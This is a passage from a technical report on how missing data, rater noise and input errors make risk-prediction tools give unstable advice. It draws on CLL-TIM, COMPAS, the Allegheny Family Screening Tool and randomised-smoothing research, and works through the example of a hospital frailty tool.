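Confident predictions, meaning those on which the algorithms agreed, were clearly better than the rest. With all gaps allowed, they had a Matthews correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.29 for all predictions. On this measure, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, more than four in ten of the confident high-risk predictions were wrong. The algorithms can agree on a wrong answer when the patient's clinical stage is missing, because it was never missing in development and they had not learned to do without it.

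The 94% is based on about 19 high-risk predictions. Agius and colleagues give a 95% interval of 94.1% to 94.4%, which is far too narrow for so few predictions. A standard calculation gives roughly 75% to 99%. Raising the upper limit to 0.65 halved the false alarms but increased the number of missed patients, and the researchers say the higher limit needs testing on new patients.

The usual prognostic score, the CLL-IPI, needs five inputs and gives no result if any is missing. It could score only seven of the 1,099 patients (0.6%), while CLL-TIM could score all of them. The fairer comparison counts only the 25% of patients for whom CLL-TIM made a confident prediction, which is still far more than the CLL-IPI could score.

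The hospitals have since begun to enter clinical stage and IGHV status in structured fields, which is another way to prompt staff for the values. A buyer can avoid much of this surprise by checking, before it signs a contract, how often each input is missing from its own records. The Danish team also checks every three months whether the inputs have changed, because waiting for the outcomes would take two years.

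### Tests that delete values at random

Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, present CACTUS, a classification tool for small and incomplete medical datasets. They used it to identify bladder cancer among 568 patients with a history of blood in their urine. They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and checked whether each model still ranked the same inputs as most important. A doctor may reasonably distrust a model that explains its results by different inputs from one month to the next.

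When 30% of the values were missing, nine of CACTUS's ten most important inputs stayed in its top ten, compared with six for LightGBM, a widely used tree method. CACTUS also found a larger share of the cancers than the other models at every level of missing data. For the whole group, however, the importance scores of a random forest changed less than those of CACTUS.

The advice can change even when the rankings are stable, and the study doesn't report how many patients' classifications changed. Random deletion is also the mildest kind of gap, as in Zhao and Welsch's tests of damaged records. In the Danish hospitals, the most important inputs were missing for most patients at once.

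In its own test, the hospital should hide ratings in the same pattern as they go missing in practice. If blanks are most common at night and among confused patients, it should hide more ratings from those groups, then count how often the advice changes and for whom. Where the chance of a blank depends on frailty itself, the hospital can use the ratings nurses made after finding the line empty, because only those show what the blanks would have contained.

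## Making the advice less sensitive to noise

A rating from a second nurse would change the advice for about 20% of the hospital's patients with two admissions. The hospital can lower that share by improving the ratings, changing the formula or presenting the advice differently. It should begin with the ratings, because the formula treats a 4 the same whether the patient is fairly fit or the nurse was lenient.

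### Clearer scales and fewer vague items

With an unmarked line from 0 to 10, each nurse has to decide what a 5 means. Anchors, which are short descriptions printed at points along the line, give all the nurses the same definition, for example "5: walks alone but needs help with shopping". Nurses can also rate the same practice cases and discuss where their ratings differ.

Both remedies mainly reduce consistent differences between nurses. If all the nurses adopted one standard, the SEM would fall from 1 to 0.8 points and reliability would rise from 0.75 to 0.82. The flip rate for patients with two admissions would fall from 20% to 17%. Real training will probably achieve less. The lower disagreement among trained evaluators in Texas is only weak evidence that training works. New anchors can shift the average mark, so the hospital should recheck the formula's calibration after introducing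 them.

Some items are too noisy to keep. Suppose the developers add a nurse's impression of how unmotivated the patient seems, with an SD of 2, a reliability of 0.3 and a fitted weight of 0.15. If this impression is unrelated to frailty, the AUC among patients with two admissions rises from 0.71 to 0.73, but the flip rate also rises, from 20% to 23%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would keep the item. The decision is easier for a form that adds up its items without weighting them, because an item with a reliability near zero adds almost nothing but noise to the total.

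### Averaging raters

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* ratings when a single rating has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For two nurses this is 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86. The table shows the effect on patients with two admissions if the hospital keeps its present formula.

| Nurses per patient | Reliability | Chance of a visit for a patient whose average rating would be 3 | Flip rate if new nurses repeat the assessment |
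|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 7% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2% | 11% |

Adding a second nurse halves the chance of a wrong visit for the patient in the third column, but reduces the flip rate by only a quarter. Many of the flips come from patients very close to the cut-off, and averaging hardly helps them. For example, a patient whose average would be 4 gets a visit 49% of the time with one nurse and 48% with two. The flip rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nurses, so halving it takes four nurses.

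The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the same nurse rates the patient twice, her tendency to rate harshly or leniently affects both ratings, and reliability rises only to about 0.82 even if she has forgotten her first rating. It may rise even less if two nurses confer before rating.

The hospital could ask for a second rating only when the first is within 1.5 points of the cut-off, as it is for about half the patients with two admissions. This would halve the extra work and keep most of the benefit, because averaging in a second rating would change the advice for fewer than 4% of patients further from the cut-off. Even so, each extra rating would be worth at most about 3% of a visit, or less than four minutes of a two-hour visit. The main reason to ask for one would still be that similar patients should get similar advice.

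The second nurse should not see the first mark, or she may simply confirm it. The input to the software also needs to specify whether it is a single mark or an average, because the right weight is 0.40 for a single mark and 0.46 for an average.

### Regularisation and training with added noise

Regularisation discourages large weights. When developers fit a model, they normally look for the weights that give the smallest error on the training data. In ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, they minimise

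error on the training data + *λ* × sum of the squared weights

A larger *λ* produces smaller weights, so an error in any input moves the score less. This is most useful when a model has many inputs and few training cases, because some of its weights will then be large by chance.

Although the hospital's weight of 0.4 is not large by chance, a penalty could halve it to 0.2 while leaving the prediction for a patient of average frailty unchanged. The flip rate for patients with two admissions would then fall from 20% to 14%, but their order of risk would stay the same. If the visiting team could see only half of these patients and chose those with the highest predicted risk, it would visit the same people as before, and a second nurse's assessment would change the list just as often.

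Developers can achieve a similar effect by adding random noise to the training inputs. For a straight-line prediction *wx* of an outcome *y*, adding noise with variance *σ*² to *x* changes the average squared error to

average of (*y* − *wx*)² + *σ*²*w*²

The second term is a ridge penalty, so training with noise is equivalent here to penalising steep slopes. In a logistic formula like the hospital's, a little noise adds about ½*σ*²*w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the usual measure of error, where *p* is the predicted risk. This penalises steepness most where the risk is near 50%. For a curved model, training with noise approximates a penalty on steepness only if the model already fits well and the noise is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Larger noise blurs the curve, including any real feature narrower than the noise.

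Whether the hospital should want this depends on which ratings the developers trained on. If they used averages over many nurses, they would have fitted a weight of 0.53, and adding noise with an SD of 1 would lower it to the 0.40 that suits a single nurse's mark. But if they used single marks, the data already contained the noise. Adding it again would lower the weight to 0.32 and the flip rate only from 20% to 19%. The tool would also report a 49% risk for a patient with a mark of 8 whose risk is 55%.

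Some models handle noisy input badly unless they are trained with noise. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained models made of one-question rules, such as "is the value above 5?", on breast cancer data and measured their accuracy under heavy input noise. A model trained on clean data got 26.3% of cases right, while one trained on noisy copies got 99.3% and one whose training calculated the effect of the noise exactly got 100%. They attribute the first result to mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly every case the same answer. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also reports that tree models were unstable under any input noise unless they were trained with noise. Both studies ran the models on deliberately noisy copies of each case, so their results exaggerate the problem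 for a tool that receives one ordinary rating.

### Monotonic constraints and averages of models

A monotonic constraint stops the predicted risk from falling when a chosen input rises. In a decision tree, the software rejects any split that would break this rule. The constraint prevents the zigzags that chance patterns in the training data can cause. It also makes checking easier, because if marks of 4 and 6 lead to the same advice, so does every mark between them.

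The constraint fixes the direction of the response but does not limit its steepness, so the hospital's formula satisfies it and still has a flip rate of 20%. The constraint can also be wrong for some inputs. Very low and very high body weight can both be dangerous, and the frailest patients may be readmitted less often if many of them move to a hospice. The developers should ask clinicians about each input before imposing a direction.

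Another option is to train many models on different samples of the data and average their predictions. This mainly reduces the instability that comes from the choice of training data, but it can also soften jumps in the prediction. Suppose a single decision tree raises the risk from 15% to 30% at a rating of 4.5. A one-point error in the rating then changes the prediction by either 0 or 15 percentage points. If 20 trees have that jump at ratings spread evenly between 2.5 and 6.5, the same error in the middle of the range changes the average by about 4 percentage points.

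But all the models receive the same mark, so averaging them cannot correct a nurse's error. In Zhao and Welsch's noise test, the random forest, which averages many trees, lost more accuracy than any other model.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Other researchers had already proposed it to protect image classifiers from attackers when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee, meaning one that nobody can extend without knowing more about the classifier. The method takes any existing classifier, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to many copies of the input, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives the most common answer with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, the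 smoothed answer cannot change for any change in the input smaller than

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

*R* is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With only two answers, the formula reduces to *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>).

Suppose a badly fitted model advises a visit for every mark of 4 or more, except for marks between 4.9 and 5.1, where a few unusual patients in the training data led it to advise no visit. A patient with a mark of 5 falls into this gap. With *σ* = 1, the model advises a visit for about 76% of the noisy copies of her mark, so the smoothed model advises one. Its advice stays the same for any error in her mark of less than 0.71 points.

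The hospital's own formula has no such gaps. For a patient with two admissions and a mark of 5, 83% of noisy copies lead to a visit, so the certified radius is 0.97 points, exactly the distance from 5 to the cut-off at 4.03. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the boundary between the answers is a straight line, smoothing doesn't change the classifier's answers, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, which can be calculated without smoothing. Smoothing the hospital's formula would therefore leave the flip rate at 20%.

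Even where smoothing helps, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, and an answer that is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong. Developers cannot calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly for most models, so they estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability. Horváth and colleagues report that 100,000 runs per case is typical. With 100 runs, the guarantee could not cover changes larger than about 1.5*σ* at 99.9% confidence, even if every run gave the same answer. Horváth and colleagues avoid sampling for the one-question rules in their own study by calculating the probabilities exactly.

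More noise allows a larger radius but reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and chose the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Best *σ* | Right without any change to the photograph | Right, and certified to stay right within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
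| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph. For example, it allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels.

### Why the guarantee transfers poorly to ratings and categories

The entries on a form, unlike pixels, don't share one scale. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that standard smoothing certifies the same distance in every direction. For the hospital, that would treat one point of frailty like one admission, although nurses often misjudge frailty by a point and the computer seldom miscounts admissions. Newer variants allow a different distance for each input, so the hospital could base these distances on its measured SEMs.

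Categories cause a more serious problem. If the software records "lives alone" as 1 and "does not live alone" as 0, a change of 0.1 has no meaning. The intrusion-detection study certified radii of at most 0.15, while a yes-or-no entry flips only when its value moves by 0.5. The study concludes that its certificate understates robustness for such entries, because no permitted change could flip one. But this also means that the certificate does not cover wrongly ticked boxes, which a hospital might be worried about.

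Researchers have designed certificates for discrete inputs that give the number of entries that can change without changing the output. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the certificate in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) covered about 1.7 more changed pixels on average than the ordinary kind. One or two pixels hardly matter in an image with hundreds, but two wrong answers on a short form can make it describe a different patient. The random noise these methods add is also unrealistic for ratings. The method in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) replaces a value with any of the others with equal probability, so a frailty score of 4 would become a 9 as often as a 5.

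*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate guarantees against errors in numbers and errors in categories do not guarantee robustness when both occur together. Suppose the hospital's formula also added 0.3 to the log-odds for living alone, and a patient's log-odds were 0.39 above the cut-off. She would still get the visit if her frailty mark were 0.9 points too low, which would lower her log-odds by 0.36, or if the living-alone box were wrongly left unticked, which would lower them by 0.3. Both errors together would lower them by 0.66, and she would not get the visit.

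Delattre and colleagues derived a joint certificate for errors in numerical and categorical inputs, and tested it on a simple classifier that predicts income from census data. With all categories correct, they could certify more than 30% of cases as right even if the numerical inputs changed by a combined 1.9 SDs. If two categories could be wrong, they could certify none beyond 0.75 SDs. Horváth and colleagues measured the effect of wrong categories alone, on the same census data and on credit data. The table shows the share of cases that their model certifiably got right, averaged over the two outcomes so that the more common one did not dominate.

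| Categorical entries that may be wrong | Census data, 8 categorical inputs | Credit data, 7 categorical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 13.6% |

These are worst cases, in which the most damaging entry takes its most damaging value, so they predict the flip rate poorly.

### Graded scores and borderline categories

The hospital could also show nurses the risk without any recommendation. The score has no sudden jump, but nurses still have to decide whether to arrange a visit. If one nurse arranges visits for everyone above 20% and another for everyone above 30%, the hospital has replaced one cut-off with several and no longer knows what they are. A graded score works better when the response can also be graded, for example with longer visits for patients at higher risk.

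A borderline category is a compromise. Suppose the tool advises no visit below 15%, a phone call from 15% to 25%, and a visit above 25%. For patients with two admissions, the new boundaries are at ratings of about 3.2 and 4.8.

| Type of advice | Patients whose advice changes at all after a second rating | Patients who change between "visit" and "no visit" |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 20% | 20% |
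| Two boundaries with a phone call between them | 34% | 3% |

The flip rate rises because a small error can now change the advice in two places. But most of the changes are now between neighbouring categories, and a patient who gets a phone call instead of a visit loses less than one who gets nothing. If the nurse is simply told to use her judgment in borderline cases, the final decisions may vary as much as before, whereas a second rating or a short call gives her new information.

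A narrow middle category is less useful, because a single error can move a person across it. COMPAS, a risk assessment that US courts use, gives scores from 1 to 10, and *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) describes these as grouped into low, medium and high. In the study's sample from a mental health court, 67% of participants were at low risk of re-arrest, 20% medium and 13% high. A court that responds differently to each label has two boundaries where an error can change its response, compared with nine if it responds differently to each score. If an organisation adds categories, its flip-rate limit should give more weight to changes across two boundaries than to changes across one.

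### The dispute over short models

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that short, public formulas are safer than long or secret ones. They say that COMPAS uses up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, and that with over 100 manual entries, an error rate of 1% could put several mistakes on almost everyone's form. The company keeps the formula secret, so a defendant cannot check the calculation. They also cite research in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complex ones.

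The company, Northpointe (now equivant), had already disputed the number in 2018, when answering a different paper. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and the risk assessment has only six inputs. In 2020 Northpointe also replied directly to Rudin and colleagues. In that reply, as quoted in their rejoinder, the company accused them of confusing complexity with secrecy and said that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring.

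In that rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues concede that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. They answer that an agency's access does not help the person being scored. They also argue that if far shorter models are as accurate, nobody has shown that the remaining questions are necessary. The counts of six and 26 may both be right, because the formula combines a few subscales, each built from several answers.

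The more entries a form has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. In a slide from *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calculates that 137 entries with a 1% error rate give a 75% chance of at least one mistake. That is correct if the errors are independent. But only about 40% of forms would contain two or more mistakes, so "almost everyone" exaggerates how common multiple mistakes are. With 26 entries and the same error rate, the chance of at least one mistake falls to 23%.

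A mistake also tends to matter less on a long form. If a score runs from 0 to 100 and every entry has equal weight, a wrong entry that moves its part of the score from one end to the other raises or lowers the total by 100 divided by the number of entries.

| Entries | Chance of at least one mistake | Effect of one mistake | Average error in the score, over all forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 75% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
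| 26 | 23% | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 6% | 16.7 points | 1.0 point |

If people's scores are equally spread out on each form, the flip rate is roughly proportional to the last column, so the longest form gives the most stable advice. But a longer form can give less stable advice when its questions have little to do with one another, because scores then bunch together and a small error moves more people across the cut-off.

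One entry can sharply change a short model's output. The rejoinder gives an example of a readable rule, without recommending it for use: predict arrest for men aged 19 or 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. A clerk who types 4 instead of 3 for a 30-year-old's prior offences reverses the prediction. Rudin and colleagues themselves report a case from California in which someone greatly understated a defendant's criminal history when entering it into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released and murdered a bystander before his trial.

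Longer forms can reduce the effect of errors of judgment. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to items as well as raters. Ten items that measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.3, have a combined reliability of 0.81. The gain is smaller if one nurse who rates severely fills in all ten, because her severity affects every answer.

Rudin and colleagues have a stronger argument about finding mistakes. A nurse can check six entries against the file in a minute, but nobody will check 137 for every patient. A public formula also lets an outsider check whether a strange score is a mistake. They list people with long criminal records and low scores, including one with 22 arrests and the lowest possible violence score. They could not tell whether a wrong entry, a faulty calculation or the formula itself was responsible. A long form with a public formula would remove that uncertainty too,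 so these cases are an argument against secrecy more than against length.

*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a response to their article, agrees that transparency is important but points out that algorithms usually inform decisions rather than make them. The risk of reoffending is only one consideration, and no formula combines it with the others. A judge could therefore get a stable score from a simple public model and still decide similar cases differently.

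### What stability costs

Whether short models are less accurate is also disputed. The paper that equivant criticised in 2018 found that a two-question scale predicted about as well as COMPAS. The company objected that the scale's developers had probably built and tested it on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. That effect should be small with two questions and a large sample, but the company's demand for a test on people from elsewhere is reasonable. Outside criminal justice, the evidence is mixed. Zhao and Welsch's model of simple flags lost the least accuracy when they damaged the data, but it was not always the most accurate.

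Training for robustness does not always reduce accuracy. On diabetes data, Horváth and colleagues' robust models were right in 76% to 80% of cases, compared with 75% after standard training. The dataset is small, so the gain may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large loss. On images of shoes, however, accuracy fell from 95% to between 86% and 91%.

An average can also hide patients who lose a visit they need. Halving the frailty weight to 0.2 looked like an improvement for patients with two admissions, and it would cut the flip rate among patients with no admissions from 17% to 7%. But a patient with no admissions and a frailty of 8 has a risk of 31% under the original formula and 19.8% under the flatter one, which would lead the tool to advise no visit. The advice would be steadier because the tool would barely respond to frailty in people without a record of admissions, who can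 qualify for a visit only through frailty.

The hospital should therefore test every remedy on real changes as well as on noise. It could collect cases in which two nurses agree that a patient has become at least three points frailer since an earlier stay, and count how often the advice changes before and after the remedy is applied. It should also check calibration separately for the frailest patients in each admissions group. If the predicted risks for those patients fall below their actual readmission rates, the remedy has removed information along with the noise.

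## Helping users notice wrong inputs and unstable scores

Even after the hospital improves its ratings and its formula, some of the tool's advice will depend on a typing error, an outdated count or one nurse's unusual rating. Software can catch some of these errors as staff enter the data. Someone has to notice the rest and be able to correct the input and recalculate the score.

### Checks when staff enter the data

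A range check rejects impossible values. The frailty line runs from 0 to 10, so a clerk who types 50 instead of 5 gets an error message. The check would miss the error of the clerk who typed 0.5 instead of 5, because 0.5 is a possible rating. The software could prompt staff to confirm any rating below 1. With a mean of 5 and an SD of 2, the prompt would appear for only about 2% of patients, so staff may still read it.

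A consistency check compares an entry with other information about the patient. If a patient's record shows she cannot walk without help, a frailty rating of 0.5 is probably a mistake. Two nurses rating the same patient differ by more than 3 points only about 3% of the time, so the software could also flag a rating that differs by more than 3 points from one made earlier in the same stay. It could also check whether the admissions count was last updated before the latest stay.

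These checks should ask for confirmation rather than block the entry, because some patients do become much frailer in a week.

### The fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Entry checks can't catch errors that arise later, when software fetches the data. In August 2016, Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool combines more than 100 factors from county records, such as earlier reports and jail bookings, into a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff then need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

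*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault in the tool's live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some counts and yes-or-no inputs. Zero is a normal value for a family with no earlier reports, so a range check would have accepted it. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far too low. Others were too high, perhaps because some factors, such as receiving public benefits, lower the score for many families.

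The researchers recalculated the scores from correct data and compared them with the displayed ones. Their data cover 11,802 referrals for which the tool displayed a score and staff were free to decide.

| Cases | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
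| Displayed score of 11–15, all other cases | about 30% |

Staff were better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high led to visibly fewer investigations only at the top of the scale. Staff still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly shown as mandatory, some of which may have deserved it for other reasons, compared with about 45% of cases overall.

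Later decisions suggest that staff had good reasons to depart from the low scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two main explanations. Staff had heard the call and could look up the correct information in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool is introduced may not develop the same skill, and the researchers call for studies of whether they do.

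These results do not show that staff recognised the scores as wrong, because someone who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the underestimated families. Staff did give the score some weight, since they investigated 58% of the cases that would have been mandatory before the tool's launch and 71% afterwards. They probably combined the score with their own reading of the case, which limits the harm from a wrong score even if nobody notices the error.

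The study was also retrospective. The errors were not randomly assigned, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers could not recreate the faulty scores for earlier cases, so they could not see how staff had treated similar families without the tool. They also could not vary staff members' experience or access to records, so both explanations remain untested.

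According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), researchers compared the county system's scores with their own before launch, and managers reviewed monthly quality reports afterwards, but the wrong scores still reached staff. The pre-launch comparison used historical records, whereas the fault affected live queries. In a survey, nearly three-quarters of hotline staff said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The county was planning a function for reporting such scores.

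The county has since fixed the fault. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says that in December 2018 a second version replaced the first, with different data sources and a new display. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool is in use and does not mention the fault. An advocacy newsletter, PMC Intelligence Desk's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), says that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 and has published no findings.

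### When people follow wrong advice

People often fail to correct a computer's mistakes, even when they have the information to do so. Psychologists call this automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that complex tasks and time pressure make it worse, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. They also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

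*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental work by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. It also cites Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), who found that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. Overriding the advice can also do harm. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

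In the Allegheny survey, more than 60% of hotline staff said they rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Many had already searched them, but others saw no need because the score was based on the same data. The second reason is a poor one, because comparing the records with the score is how staff would discover that the software had misread the records.

How much attention people pay to a score also depends on its value. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. If nurses behave similarly, errors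 that produce extreme scores, such as a blank read as zero, are the most important to catch at entry.

The Allegheny staff had time, authority and their own source of information. The hospital's visiting team would have none of that information if it received only a list of names. A nurse who knows the patient should therefore see the advice first, because she can spot a mistyped rating or a forgotten admission.

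### Showing the inputs beside the score

The Allegheny tool displayed a score but none of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, because staff could have seen a zero where they knew of earlier reports. They also see a risk that staff would have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original records, and missed more high-risk families.

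The hospital can avoid most of this risk because its tool has only two inputs. The screen can show both values, who entered them and when, with a link to the original form. A tool with 100 inputs has to show a selection, and many suppliers choose the inputs that contributed most to the score. A count that the software wrongly reads as zero contributes nothing, so it would not appear on that list. The display should therefore always include a few important inputs, even when their value is zero.

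### A warning for the running example

Displaying the inputs won't reveal a plausible rating that another nurse would have made differently. For that, the software can use the double-rating study. Suppose a nurse gives a patient with two admissions a frailty of 4. The risk is 19.8%, just below the cut-off. A second nurse's mark would lead to a visit 56% of the time, so the screen could say:

> The patient's frailty was rated 4 on the ward today. Her number of admissions last year, updated today, is 2. Her risk is 19.8%, and the advice is no visit. **This advice may change.** For patients with these entries, a second nurse's rating would lead to a visit about 56 times in 100. Could you ask a colleague to rate her before she leaves, without telling them the first rating?

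If the second nurse marks 5, the average is 4.5, the risk is about 23% and the patient gets a visit. If the second nurse marks 3, the advice stays the same.

The hospital has to decide how unstable the advice must be before the warning appears.

| Warn if the chance of a change is at least | Frailty marks that trigger the warning | Share of patients with two admissions who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.2 to 5.2 | 46% |
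| 1 in 3 | 3.0 to 4.5 | 24% |

Nurses would probably soon ignore a warning that appeared for almost half of these patients. With the stricter rule, a second nurse's rating would change the advice for 43% of the patients with a warning and 13% of those without one. The stricter rule would cover about half of all such changes.

The warning is only about the stability of the advice. The 19.8% risk already reflects uncertainty about whether the patient will be readmitted, and a second rating can't remove that uncertainty. The warning should also include a next step for the nurse, because a nurse who sees only "low confidence" may have no better option than to follow the advice anyway.

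### An experiment with disagreeing admissions scores

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when experts see one of two equally plausible scores. Working with a highly selective US university in its 2022 admissions cycle, they trained two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. The models used the same inputs and method, but one learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two. They were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on earlier applicants.

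The researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The correlation between their scores was 0.75, the same as between the marks of two nurses in the hospital.

Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. About 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter.

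The results vary erratically with the size of the disagreement. In the paper's table, the signs for applicants whom the first model scored higher are the reverse of what the paper's definition implies. With those signs corrected, officers admitted about 4.0% of applicants whose scores differed by three steps when they saw the higher score, and 1.6% when they saw the lower. At a difference of five steps, the higher score appeared to hurt applicants, with 0.4% admitted when officers saw it and 4.7% when they saw the lower score. This reversal has no obvious explanation, so chance is a more likely cause than a real effect in both directions.

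The officers may have given the score little weight, or used it but allowed for small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, never as a cut-off, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Each officer saw a single score with no sign that another model disagreed, so the study did not test whether showing uncertainty helps.

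If officers barely used the score, or already allowed for its noise, a warning about it would have changed little. Neither explanation applies as easily to the hospital, where the tool gives direct advice based on a cut-off. Nurses may follow that advice more closely, which would make a warning more useful there.

### An experiment in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool similar to Allegheny's in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly chose which households' risk scores the teams deciding on investigations could see. The trial included 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and summarised the family's history. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

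Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not this way of combining them, and some alternative versions gave weaker results. The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not conclusive.

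Seeing a score did not change the teams' overall investigation rate or the relationship between the score and the chance of an investigation. Their notes mentioned family structure and changes over time somewhat more often when they could see a score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved the teams effort in piecing together the family's history, leaving them more attention for the current allegation. The reduction in harm was concentrated in complex cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

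The bottom-left corner of the screen also displayed the probability of removal from home, which ranged from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. The trial did not compare displays, but this suggests that people may overlook an error range in small print. The hospital should put its warning next to the advice.

Before the trial, the teams had also practised with examples in which the score alone would mislead them, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history. Similar training could show nurses what their tool leaves out. To test the warning, the hospital could display it for a random half of qualifying patients and count how often nurses ask for a second rating and how often the advice changes.

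### Correcting an input and recalculating

Noticing a wrong input achieves little if nobody will correct it. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, was denied parole in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), the reason was a high score from COMPAS. He found an error in one of the inputs but could not persuade anyone to correct it. He also could not show how much the error had affected his score, because the company behind COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret.

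He returned to the parole board the following year with the same score and had to argue for release despite it. The board granted parole, and he left prison in May 2017. The newspaper suggests that he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to challenge the score. That is possible, but without the weights, nobody outside the company can tell whether the error mattered.

Publishing the weights would have let Rodríguez calculate how the wrong answer affected his score. Even if the weights stayed secret, someone with access to the software could have entered the correct answer and compared the two scores. A right to have the score recalculated would therefore have helped him without anyone having to resolve the dispute over secret and complex models.

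The hospital's procedure could be short:

1. The patient or any member of staff can report a wrong entry.
2. A named person checks it against the original record before the patient leaves.
3. Staff correct the source record as well, so that the error does not return.
4. The software recalculates the score and tells the visiting team if the advice changes.
5. The hospital keeps the old score and the reason for the correction.

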